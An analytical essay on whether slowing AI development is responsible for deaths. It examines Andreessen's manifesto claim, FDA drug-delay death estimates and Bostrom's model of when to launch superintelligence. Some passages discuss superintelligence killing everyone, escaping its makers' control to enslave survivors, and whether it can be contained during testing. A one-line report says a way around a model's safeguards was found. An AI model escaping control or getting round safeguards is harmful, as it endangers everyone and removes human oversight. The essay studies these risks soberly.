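# Is slowing AI development responsible for the deaths that faster AI might have prevented?

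## What the claim says and what would have to be shown

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the American investor Marc Andreessen wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and called deaths "preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing" a "form of murder".

The two sentences belong to a dispute about how fast companies should develop AI. Accelerationists want them to go as fast as possible. Their opponents want a slowdown, meaning any deliberate reduction in the pace of developing the most capable AI systems, from one company's restraint to an international ban. Much of the hope and fear concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual field. Such a system might cure most diseases but might also kill everyone. Axios, in *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says*, pointed out that the two sides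 agree on how powerful AI will be, while a separate camp of critics, many of them academics, dismisses both as hype and worries about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The dispute has sharpened since 2023, with new calls for a slowdown in 2026.

### The passage and its reception

Andreessen posted the manifesto on 16 October 2023. Most of its roughly 5,200 words praise technology, growth and free markets. Just before the lines about murder, he called AI a "universal problem solver" and wrote that it can save lives "if we let it". He said medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and that AI can fix "scores of common causes of death". He named three, which were car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He gave no figures and did not explain how AI would fix any of them.

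He was already famous when he wrote this. He had co-written Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded the browser company Netscape (James Pethokoukis, *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*). He later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and he sits on Meta's board. Axios put his fortune at around $1.8 billion and said that early AI investors like him stand to gain most from the technology. His financial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it.

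Andreessen's "any deceleration" allows no exceptions, and "will cost lives" is a flat prediction. But "a form of murder" is vaguer than "murder", and he doesn't say who the murderer is. He later wrote that his enemies are "not bad people" but bad ideas, and listed deceleration among them. It is hard to see how a death could be any form of murder unless somebody committed it.

Journalists reported the claim in different ways. Rachyl Jones, in Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023), quoted both sentences on the day the manifesto was published. The headline of TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* shortened them to "slowing down AI development is murder". 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* replaced deceleration with regulation, a word Andreessen barely used. Jones found it only in a complaint about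 "regulatory capture". The replacement changes the claim, because a company that holds back its own product slows AI without any regulation, and plenty of regulation would hardly slow AI at all. Current Affairs' *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023) called anyone who slows AI "essentially a murderer", an accusation against people that Andreessen had stopped short of making.

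Most of the criticism concerned parts of the essay other than its claim about deaths. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) praised the lines about saving lives. The columnist thought Andreessen would have made a powerful case that slowing innovation is riskier than innovating if he had stopped there, but that his list of enemies weakened it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) treated the manifesto as an example of cyberlibertarianism, a free-market politics that regards democratic government as an obstacle to innovation. A commentator at Fortune (2023) did address the claim about deaths, asking who really wanted to slow down AI for medical or scientific work and why the argument left out the people whom AI might kill.

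On 1 January 2026, Andreessen's firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast in which its two founders discuss the essay.

### Three claims that need separate support

Andreessen's two sentences, read as an accusation, contain three claims:

- Slowing AI leads to deaths that would not otherwise occur (the causal claim).
- The people who slow AI are morally responsible for those deaths (the blame claim).
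- Their responsibility is of the kind that a murderer bears (the murder claim).

The causal claim depends on what would have happened if AI had developed faster. Nobody can observe that, so supporters of the claim have to argue for it. Suppose a government holds up the largest general-purpose AI models for a year, and a woman dies in a car crash during that year. Her death is a result of the slowdown only if those models would have led to safer cars or better trauma care where she lived, in time to save her. If those improvements come from small specialised systems, which the government left alone, she would have died anyway. This is why the question in Fortune about science and medicine is a good one. Slowing the most capable systems is a different policy from slowing medical AI, and the number of deaths caused by slowing the most capable systems depends on how much medicine needs them.

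The commentator's other question, about lives that AI could end, shows that "cost lives" is ambiguous. A slowdown might result in some deaths and prevent others, and Andreessen's sentence is true if the slowdown results in any deaths at all. Anyone deciding on a slowdown will want to know the net effect. Everyone eventually dies, so a "preventable" death can only mean one that some available action would have postponed. People can disagree about how long the postponement must be and what makes an action available.

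Proving that slowing AI caused deaths would not prove that the people who slowed it are to blame. Someone is causally responsible for an outcome if they made a difference to it, and morally responsible if they deserve blame for it. Suppose a signalman stops a train because he has found a cracked rail, and a patient dies because the surgeon on board arrives two hours late. The signalman made a difference to that death, but we wouldn't blame him, because he had a good reason to stop the train and could not have known about the patient. People who slow AI can't say they didn't know, since Andreessen and others have told them that they expect deaths to follow. But many of them say they have a good reason, which is that AI may be dangerous. Whether they are to blame depends largely on how good that reason is.

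The murder claim needs still more support. A driver who looks at his phone and runs over a child deserves blame for the death, but he is not a murderer. English and American law reserve the word for killings that meet a demanding test about the killer's state of mind, and treat many other blameworthy killings as manslaughter. The murder claim also assumes that slowing AI is killing people, when it may be closer to failing to save them. Andreessen didn't argue that slowing AI meets the test or that it is killing. He may have meant only that the wrong is as grave as murder, which would be easier to defend but would still need an argument.

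The other claims depend on the causal claim. If it is false, there are no deaths to blame anyone for. Someone who accepts it and rejects the rest can still seriously argue that faster development would save lives, that this is a strong reason to speed up, and that people who disagree are mistaken but not guilty of murder.

### How many people die

If AI could end all death, each day of delay would mean losing as many lives as the world now loses in a day. According to United Nations estimates and projections from the 2024 edition of *World Population Prospects*, tabulated by Statistics Times (2025), 62.4 million people died in 2024, or about 170,900 a day, and 63.6 million are projected to die in 2026, or about 174,300 a day. *All countries*, from the French demographic institute INED, puts the world's population in 2026 at 8.3 billion, so about one person in 130 is projected to die that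 year.

Such totals are estimates, because many countries keep poor records of deaths. For 2023, the United Nations estimates 61.7 million deaths, while the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre whose data appear in Our World in Data's *Causes of Death*, estimates 60.0 million. This gap of under 3 percent makes no difference to the argument about AI, but the trend might. As populations grow and age, the United Nations expects 80 million deaths in 2040 and 92 million in 2050, so a year of delay then would leave more people exposed than a year of delay now.

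The causes of death Andreessen named account for a small part of the total in a normal year. Accidents of every kind, including car crashes, cause around 4 percent of deaths, or some 2.4 million. Homicide and battle deaths together, which include friendly fire, make up less than 1 percent. The share from pandemics is harder to state because they kill very few people in most years and a great many in a few. Annual deaths from all causes rose from 58.4 million in 2019 to 69.7 million in 2021. Heart disease and cancer account for half of all deaths every year. So the argument applies to tens of millions of deaths only if it relies on Andreessen's remark about medicine and new cures, and only if AI delivers cures for the diseases that mostly kill old people.

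About five million children under five die each year, and Our World in Data notes that vaccination, basic medicines, rehydration and better care of newborns could prevent a large share of these deaths. These remedies already exist, so faster AI would save those children only if it helped someone pay for the remedies and deliver them.

The figure of 174,300 deaths a day is thus an upper limit. A slowdown would reach it only if faster AI would have ended death from every cause at once, for everyone, and if each day of slowdown delayed that by a full day.

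### Four ways of slowing AI

Andreessen wrote of "any deceleration", which lumps together people who do quite different things.

A company can hold back its own work. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a select group of firms because it considered the model's hacking abilities too powerful for a broad release and wanted to give organisations time to strengthen their defences, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). This restricted release rather than development, so the model existed but most people couldn't use it. When a single company holds back, a rival may also soon offer something similar, in which case hardly anyone dies who would otherwise have lived.

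A state can forbid companies to proceed. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the order forced it to take both offline for all users, the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon researchers had found. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, but Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations.

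This episode is a useful test of the causal claim. About 3.1 million people died around the world in those 18 days. To say how many deaths the order caused, one would need to know how many of those people Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have saved. Anthropic had launched both products only days earlier, so the answer may well be none. Taken literally, "any deceleration" still covers the order. Techdirt, Masnick and Bode's technology blog, noted the irony that the order came from a president whose campaign Andreessen had backed in 2024.

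States have not agreed to ban advanced AI, but they have agreed to ban other technologies. Members of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, undertake never to develop chemical weapons. If states agreed to a similar ban on superintelligence and kept to it, no rival would step in when one company or country stopped. The causal claim would be strongest in this case, because the delay would be real and worldwide, but responsibility would be spread over many governments and the voters and legislators behind them.

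A citizen or researcher can also campaign for a slowdown. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said publicly that almost everyone at the leading AI companies sees a decent chance that their systems could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (Merchant 2026) describes this as a protest against the companies' safety practices, so Coxon is a mild case; others campaign for an outright ban. Even they have to persuade a company or a legislature, whose members then make their own decision, before any laboratory works more slowly and any cure is delayed.

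## The accelerationist case that slowing AI kills

Andreessen's two sentences state a conclusion but give almost none of the reasoning for it. A defender would have to supply the rest, roughly as follows.

1. AI will lead to cures and other life-saving inventions that would otherwise come later or never. *Nearly stated: the manifesto says that AI "can" save lives.*
2. If somebody slows AI by a year, those inventions arrive about a year later, and the people they would have saved in the meantime die. *Stated, without the timing.*
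3. Slowing AI is a deliberate act that stops people who are willing and able to build it. *Hinted at.*
4. The people who slow AI know that deaths will follow, or have had good reason to expect it. *Missing.*
5. Anyone who knowingly stops a rescue without a good enough reason is responsible for the deaths of the people the rescuer would have saved. *Missing.*
6. The dangers of AI are not a good enough reason. *Asserted without argument.*
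7. So the people who slow AI are responsible for those deaths.

The charge of murder needs a further premise, also missing, about how grave that responsibility is.

A year's delay in AI could delay cures by a year even though new medicines need years of trials. Suppose AI would discover a cure in 2030 and trials would take eight years. Patients would get it in 2038, but if a slowdown pushed the discovery back to 2031, they would get it in 2039. The common objection that trials take years whatever AI does is stronger if laboratories already have more promising drugs than they can test. An extra discovery would then join a queue, and making it a year earlier might help nobody.

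The accusation is serious because it includes the claim that slowing AI stops a rescue. Most of us could give more to medical research than we do, and few people would call us killers for it. Holding back a lifeguard who is about to dive in seems much worse than failing to dive in oneself, though philosophers disagree about how close it comes to killing. Andreessen's phrases "if we let it" and "prevented from existing" hint that slowing AI is like holding back the lifeguard.

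In the manifesto, Andreessen comes closest to saying what his opponents know or want when he groups deceleration with "de-growth" and "depopulation" and calls them a "nihilistic wish" for, among other things, "more suffering and death". If that were true, people who slow AI would want the deaths. Andreessen offers no evidence for it, and it is hard to reconcile with his statement that his enemies are not bad people.

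He similarly dismisses the dangers of AI without weighing them against the lives he expects it to save. He lists "existential risk", the risk that humanity dies out or never recovers from some disaster, among the slogans of a "demoralization campaign". He also calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral", which says, roughly, that people should hold back a new technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. Others have done the weighing, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who models when to launch superintelligence without accusing anyone. Without such weighing, the argument will only persuade people who already think the danger is negligible.

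### Drug approval and the "second thalidomide disaster"

The argument is much older than the dispute over AI. Andreessen applies a version of it to nuclear power, calling its obstruction "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". Critics of American drug regulation have taken the argument furthest and have quantified it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Before 1962, a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked, and the drug could go on sale if the agency did not object in time. Then thalidomide, a sedative that women took during pregnancy, caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies, mainly in Europe and Australia. The FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey had kept it off the American market because she thought the tests were inadequate. But the political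 scientist David Seidman recounts in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that doctors received over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and gave them to about 20,000 American patients. Women who took them early in pregnancy gave birth to ten deformed babies. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962, which required companies to prove that new drugs worked, removed the time limit on the FDA and put human trials under the agency's supervision.

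In an article published by the Cato Institute (2024), an American free-market think tank, Charles Hooper and David Henderson call this law a second thalidomide disaster, worse than the first. They say it has led to "six decades of lost lives" because companies developed and sold fewer good drugs, and that it would have done little or nothing to prevent the original tragedy. That last claim is fair for Europe and Australia, where American law did not apply. It is less fair for the ten American births, because the law's supervision of trials addressed the way thalidomide had reached those women.

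Henderson had put it more bluntly in 2017 on Econlib, an economics website, quoting his own book: "These delays are killing people." An article in the libertarian magazine Reason makes the same charge in its title, *Regulations That Are Killing Us*. Like Andreessen, these writers blame the deaths on a delay or a rule without naming anyone responsible.

The simplest death counts in this debate multiply the lives a drug saves each year by the years of delay. Misoprostol prevents the stomach ulcers that aspirin and similar painkillers can cause. Patients in some countries could get it in 1985, but the FDA did not approve it until December 1988. Sam Kazman of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a lobby group in Washington, used the FDA's estimates to conclude that the drug would have saved 8,000 to 15,000 lives a year. Three years of delay would mean 24,000 to 45,000 deaths. Beta blockers,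 which protect people who have had a heart attack, reached Europe in 1967 and the United States in 1976. Econlib reports an estimate that they save at least 10,000 lives a year, which would mean at least 90,000 deaths over nine years.

Both totals assume that American doctors would have prescribed the drug as widely in its first year as they did later, which is unlikely. A more serious problem is that the totals rely on hindsight. The FDA held up beta blockers because it feared that long-term use might cause malignant tumours, and it ordered animal studies to check. If the studies had confirmed the fear, the nine-year delay would count as one of the agency's successes. Anyone who counts only the good drugs that were delayed will always find that delay kills. A fair estimate has to include all the drugs that the rules affect, good and bad.

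### Peltzman's estimate and its critics

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman attempted such an estimate for the 1962 law. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs whose active compound nobody had marketed before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate the number without the law, he used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate new drugs to the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. Projected forward, this relationship gave about 41 new drugs a year, and he attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 a year to the law. A comparison with Britain also suggested that the law had reduced the number of new drugs, since American companies introduced slightly more than British ones in 1960 and 1961 but only about half as many from 1966 to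 1971.

Peltzman then valued the missing drugs by consumer surplus, a common economic measure of a product's benefit. It is the gap between the most that buyers would have paid and what they did pay. Some of the missing drugs might have been useless, and keeping those off the market would save patients money, so he compared demand for new drugs one year and four years after their launch. If companies had been fooling doctors with exaggerated claims before 1962, demand should have dropped sharply as the doctors learned better, but it hardly changed. After subtracting the small amount of waste this implied, he estimated the net loss to patients at $330 million to $400 million a year, about the same as a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions. He warned readers not to take the figures too literally.

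The main objection to the figure of 25 missing drugs is that the law may not have caused all of the decline. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas pointed out that Peltzman's model left out everything else that might have made drugs harder to discover or riskier to sell, and that he attributed whatever it couldn't explain to the law. Researchers may have made the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Safety testing was becoming more thorough and expensive anyway. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and companies, and one economist they quote argued that the number of adventurous new drugs would have fallen even if the FDA had done nothing. Grabowski and his colleagues thought Peltzman had probably counted the effects of other causes as effects of the law, though they did not conclude that the law was harmless. They used the British industry as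 a comparison to try to separate the law's effects from the others.

Another objection is that demand may not measure a drug's worth. Seidman noted that doctors choose drugs but don't pay for them, learn little from their own scattered cases and rely on information from the manufacturers. Strong, steady sales might therefore show only that doctors kept believing the advertising. Peltzman had partly anticipated this by checking his results against the judgments of hospitals, state committees and the American Medical Association, and he found that few drugs from either period were ineffective. Reason magazine, which summarised an early version of the study, expected the FDA to reject his premise that buyers are good judges of a drug's effectiveness.

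The study measures dollars and leaves out deaths, which limits its use in the dispute about AI. Peltzman separately tried to compare the cost of an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the cost of delaying major medical advances. Seidman called this comparison "highly speculative", because nobody knows how many disasters the law prevents, how many major advances it delays or what money value to put on a death.

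In 1985, Dale Gieringer estimated that FDA delay led to 21,000 to 120,000 lives lost per decade. He estimated that the FDA's rules prevented 5,000 casualties per decade compared with foreign rules, or 10,000 at most. Even his lowest figure for lives lost is about twice his highest figure for casualties prevented, but the range is wide, and he advised caution because the data were uncertain. His estimate appears in *Quotations*, a collection of economists' judgments on the FDA.

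More recent evidence also supports the critics. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, found that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits" for health and the wider economy. He added that studies of drug regulation should count what patients do while they wait for approval, since many turn to treatments outside the FDA's control that may be unsafe or useless.

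### Deaths that nobody sees

Critics of the FDA also explain why regulators would keep making a mistake that kills so many people. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* describes two errors, approving a harmful drug and withholding a good one. If a boy called Tommy dies from a drug's side effects, reporters interview his parents, and Congress may summon the officials who approved it. If Tommy dies because a drug that would have cured him is still waiting for approval, his parents will probably never know it existed, so no reporter calls and no official's career suffers. Officials therefore have a strong reason to prefer the second error, whose victims nobody can identify.

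The essay quotes Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller says his supervisor agreed the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. This is only Miller's account, but if it is accurate, it fits the premises about blame far better than the beta-blocker case does. The supervisor protected himself by delaying a drug he knew was good, while the officials who held up beta blockers were worried about cancer. Deaths may have followed in both cases, but most people would blame the supervisor much more.

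Accelerationists can fairly say that a slowdown has the same invisible victims. A man who dies of cancer in 2035 will not appear on television as a casualty of a decision about AI in 2027. That is a good reason to look for such deaths and count them, but it doesn't tell us how many there will be. The people whom a slowdown saves from an AI disaster would be invisible too, because they would never learn that they had been in danger.

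### How AI differs from a delayed drug

All the death counts for individual drugs start with a drug that already existed. Researchers had studied misoprostol and beta blockers, and doctors abroad were prescribing them, so critics of the FDA could point to countries where the drugs were already saving lives. No country has cures from superintelligence, so estimating the deaths from a slowdown requires guessing which diseases AI would cure, when, how well, and how soon patients would get the treatment.

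Peltzman's missing drugs are a closer parallel, since companies never developed them and nobody can name them. But he had fifteen years of records showing how many drugs companies produced under the old rules, and Britain for comparison. Even so, Grabowski and his colleagues found several other possible explanations for the decline. Nobody has a comparable record of how many cures follow from a year's progress in general AI, and a worldwide slowdown would leave no country outside it for comparison.

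Slowing AI also affects patients less directly than the FDA's delay did. The FDA held back the medicine itself, while slowing AI holds back a tool that researchers might use to find a medicine, which a company would then have to test and the FDA would have to approve. An accelerationist who accepts Hooper and Henderson's account should expect the FDA to delay cures found with AI too. Speeding up approval would then save some of the same lives without making AI any more dangerous, and it would also help with medicines that people discover without AI.

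One argument from the drug debate works against the accelerationist. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* suggests that withholding a good drug may be a worse error than approving a bad one, because approving a bad drug is an error that gets corrected. Patients become ill and complain, doctors investigate, and the company suffers the consequences. This reasoning applies reasonably well to a faulty program for reading X-rays, but not to a superintelligence that kills everyone, since nobody would be left to withdraw it.

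### The argument in 2026

Andreessen's claim, which his firm was still promoting in 2026, covers AI in general, including systems that nobody has built yet. Townhall (2026), a conservative American website, makes a milder case that accuses nobody of killing and depends mostly on tools already in use. The article responds to a September 2026 call for a slowdown by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It says that a slowdown "could cause patient harm in the long term" through missed insights, late diagnoses and tools that patients can't get.

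The drug precedent suits existing AI tools quite well. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI. One authorised in September, called Queen of Hearts, reads electrical recordings of the heart to detect heart attacks that the usual criteria miss. Because the product exists, researchers can measure how many heart attacks it catches, and could estimate what patients lose if a hospital refuses to use it.

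But slowing development of the most capable systems would leave these devices on sale. Townhall warns that alarm about the most capable models will make patients, hospitals and investors distrust medical AI of every kind. That could happen, though the article gives no evidence that it has. It also reports that a quarter of hospitalised patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, suffered harm within a single month, and that reviewers judged 43 percent of it preventable. It doesn't say how much of this harm AI would have prevented. The article criticises the political debate for lumping all AI together, but does the same when it ends by telling readers not to "slow down AI".

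Two of its examples do involve the companies whose general models a slowdown would affect. OpenAI published a case study of general-purpose AI in antibiotic discovery, and Anthropic set up biology laboratories for a drug discovery programme within days of Amodei's call. Accelerationists need this kind of evidence because it connects medicine to the systems that people want to slow. But both examples concern research, and neither includes a drug that has reached patients. Researchers could also keep using today's models during a slowdown, so patients would lose only the extra benefit that better models would have brought.

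## Bostrom's case for hurrying, which accuses no one

Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the most careful argument that delay leads to deaths. Unlike Andreessen, who dismissed the dangers of AI, Bostrom includes them in his analysis and allows that they may be very large. He still finds that people alive today would often live longer if superintelligence came soon.

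Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, is better known for warning about AI than for promoting it. According to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, he argued in 2019 that AI was a greater risk to humanity than climate change. He still thinks it might kill everyone, but he objects to people who write as if the world would be safe without it, when about 170,000 people die every day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that everyone now alive will eventually die if nobody builds it, too.

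### Only people alive today count

Bostrom's answer makes sense only on a person-affecting view, which holds that only effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we do, matter morally. If AI killed all 8.3 billion people, he would count the 8.3 billion deaths but not the later generations who would never be born. An impersonal view also counts people who might exist in the future, which makes extinction far worse. On that view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely, as Bostrom argued in 2003.

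The journalist Steven Levy pointed out to Bostrom in an interview for Wired that if AI kills everyone, nobody else will be born. Bostrom replied that he had been very concerned with that, but that this paper asks what would be best for people now alive, "like you and me and our families and the people in Bangladesh". He has also told critics that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the correct one all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that its implications are worth working out.

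Some critics objected that this misdescribes even the people now alive, many of whom want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. Their own life expectancy doesn't measure either wish. Bostrom does discuss love of family. Grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but young people might want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. Nothing similar cancels out the wish for humanity to carry on. An 80-year-old woman with that wish might turn down a gamble that would greatly increase her own life expectancy without being mistaken about her interests.

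### Where the 97 percent comes from

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it.

Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. He gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73 years, and rounding. With superintelligence, he assumes, medicine would hold the yearly risk of death at every age to its current level for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 percent. At that constant rate, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400.

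Let x be the catastrophe probability, which here means the chance that the launch kills everyone. People get 1,400 years on average if the launch succeeds and none if it fails, so launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below about 97 percent. At exactly 97 percent, people have a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years, which averages out at 42 years, two more than they would have had without the launch.

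The threshold is high because 1,400 years is so much more than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent, and if it added five years, about 11 percent. Bostrom defended the 1,400 figure in an interview on The a16z Show, the podcast of Andreessen's firm. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* dates the episode to 19 November 2026. He gave a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years and called it "maybe" a "quite conservative lower bound", since superintelligence could also reduce deaths that have nothing to do with ageing. But the range is conservative only if ageing ends, and IBTimes UK points out that neither the paper nor the interview offers clinical evidence that people could live so long.

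But doubt about ageing has to be very strong before it changes the answer much. Suppose a successful superintelligence had only a one in ten chance of ending ageing, and otherwise added nothing to anybody's life. Life expectancy after a successful launch would then be 176 years, and the threshold would still be 77 percent.

One weakness of the model is that its worst outcome is death. Some critics argued that a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control, or obeyed only a few powerful people, might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and that many people would think this worse than dying. But Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave many people alive, so the chance that it goes wrong could be even higher than 97 percent without making the launch a bad bet. Both points are fair, and which matters more depends on what life would be like for the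 survivors.

### How long to wait

A world that can choose to launch now or never can also choose to launch in ten years, when safety research might have made it less dangerous. In an appendix, Bostrom works out the best launch date.

Bostrom uses four quantities. The probability of catastrophe at launch is p, and r is the rate at which safety work lowers it. If p falls by 10 percent a year, say from 50 percent to 45 percent and then 40.5 percent, r is about 0.105. The other two are mortality hazards, meaning the chance of dying per year. He sets the hazard before launch, m0, at 1/40, or 2.5 percent, and the hazard after a successful launch, m1, at 1/1,400, or about 0.07 percent.

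Now suppose everyone waits one more year. Safety work lowers the catastrophe probability by about r × p. People also get to live through the year, and one year out of 1,400 is worth m1. Against that, a fraction m0 of them die before the launch, though this costs them the long life only if the launch would have worked, and the chance of that is 1 − p. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as r × p + m1 is greater than m0 × (1 − p), which rearranges to

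p × (m0 + r) > m0 − m1

If the risk p falls by 10 percent a year, launching as soon as it is at or below about 18.6 percent gives the longest average life. A starting risk of 5 percent is already below that level, so the best choice is to launch at once. The best delay is about 0.7 years if the risk starts at 20 percent and about 9.4 years if it starts at 50 percent.

These delays differ greatly in how much life they add. If the risk starts at 50 percent, an immediate launch gives people an average of 700 more years of life. Waiting 9.4 years raises that average to about 910, even counting the 21 percent of today's people who would die during the wait. If the risk starts at 20 percent, waiting 0.7 years adds less than one year to an average of about 1,120. So even on Bostrom's assumptions, a slowdown sometimes saves a great deal of life, and Andreessen's claim about "any deceleration" is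 wrong if he meant a net loss of life.

The formula gives the longest delays when safety work lowers the risk neither very quickly nor very slowly. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If safety work halved it every year, the best delay would be about four years, because little risk would remain after that. If safety work lowered it by only 1 percent a year, the best choice would be to launch at once, because a year of waiting would cut the risk by half a percentage point while 2.5 percent of people died. Nobody has measured how fast safety work lowers the risk, and Bostrom tries a wide range of values.

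### A death rate three times too high

The calculation also depends on m0, and Bostrom's value is too high for the next few decades. A constant hazard of 1/40 gives an average of 40 more years of life, but only by having 2.5 percent of people die every year, starting now. That would be about 207 million deaths a year, or 570,000 a day. The United Nations projects that about 0.77 percent of the population will die in 2026, which agrees with Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. His model therefore has people dying at about three times the actual rate. It offsets this later by having 8 percent of the people now alive still living a century from now.

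The go/no-go threshold of 97 percent is unaffected because it uses only the average, but the best launch date depends heavily on how many people die in the next few years. If the starting risk is 20 percent, a year of safety work lowers it by about two percentage points, which is equivalent to saving 166 million of the 8.3 billion people at risk. At Bostrom's hazard rate, 207 million people die during that year. An immediate launch would have had an 80 percent chance of saving them, which is also worth about 166 million lives. The gain and loss from waiting are nearly equal, so the best delay is short. At the actual death rate, the same calculation gives a loss of about 51 million lives from waiting, so waiting is clearly better.

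The table uses Bostrom's formula with a risk that falls by 10 percent a year and varies only the share of people who die each year before the launch.

| Risk at the start | Best delay if 2.5% die each year | Best delay if 0.77% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none |
| 20% | 0.7 years | about 11 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | about 20 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | about 24 years |

The delays in the last column are somewhat too long because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they grow older. If their annual death rate stayed at 0.77 percent, they would have an average of 130 years left. But their death rate would take decades to reach 2.5 percent, so the correct delays are nearer the last column than the middle one.

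This correction weakens the case for hurrying. On these assumptions, someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5 percent should still launch at once, but the risk above which waiting is better drops from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent. People who disagree about AI often disagree about whether the risk is above or below that.

Bostrom also assumes that the death rate falls everywhere as soon as the launch succeeds. Allowing ten years for trials and delivery would change the 18.6 percent by only a fraction of a point, because a later launch would delay those steps too.

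### Discounting, caution and a pause at the end

Bostrom then relaxes several of his assumptions, first letting people care less about years that are further away. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the distant centuries lose most of their value, and the best delay rises from 0.7 to about 2.6 years for a starting risk of 20 percent, and from 9.4 to about 11 years for 50 percent. If he also assumes that life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, the best delay falls to zero for a starting risk of 20 percent and to about 6.7 years for 50 percent. With the same discount rate, even an infinitely good life afterwards would not justify an immediate launch at a risk above about 34 percent.

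He then accounts for people valuing their hundredth extra decade less than their first. Few of us would accept a coin toss that either doubled our remaining years or killed us immediately. Using health economics estimates of how quickly the value of extra years declines, he finds that the best delays get longer and that an immediate launch is best in fewer cases. The effect is modest; the same adjustment would lower the go/no-go threshold from 97 percent to about 93 percent.

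The most important change to the model concerns when safety research progresses fastest. Until now the model has assumed that superintelligence could be launched at any time, which isn't true. Bostrom therefore separates the years before anyone can build it from any pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects moderate progress on safety in the earlier period, when researchers can study only weaker systems. Once the real system exists, they can test it and perhaps use it to help with the research. He supposes that progress would then be very rapid for some weeks or months, still fast for about a year, and increasingly slow after that. In this version, a short pause of months to a few years after the system is built is usually best. In many cases it is also best to build the system sooner than the world otherwise would.

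Bostrom is arguing that people who want to slow AI now would delay it at the wrong time. His conclusion depends on the guesses that researchers will learn much more from the finished system than from its predecessors, and that a company can keep a superintelligence contained while studying it. He assumes the second when he places the AI catastrophe at launch. If a system could cause the catastrophe while researchers were testing it, hurrying to build it would bring the danger forward, and a pause before launch would come too late to help.

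In a further version, researchers don't know how dangerous the system is. Its chance of killing everyone could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. They run a test whenever safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. The company's best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

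He also considers what would happen if medicine improved without superintelligence. Suppose we became confident that within five years ageing would slow by 90 percent. Most people alive today could then expect to live for another 50 years, and waiting that long would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years would now. So anyone who wants a long slowdown has a strong reason to support research on ageing, and anyone who thinks such research will succeed by itself has less reason to hurry with AI.

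### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom nonetheless writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". His models treat the launch date as something that somebody can choose, but nobody controls it. Governments and companies want different things, and an attempt to choose the best date might produce a much worse one.

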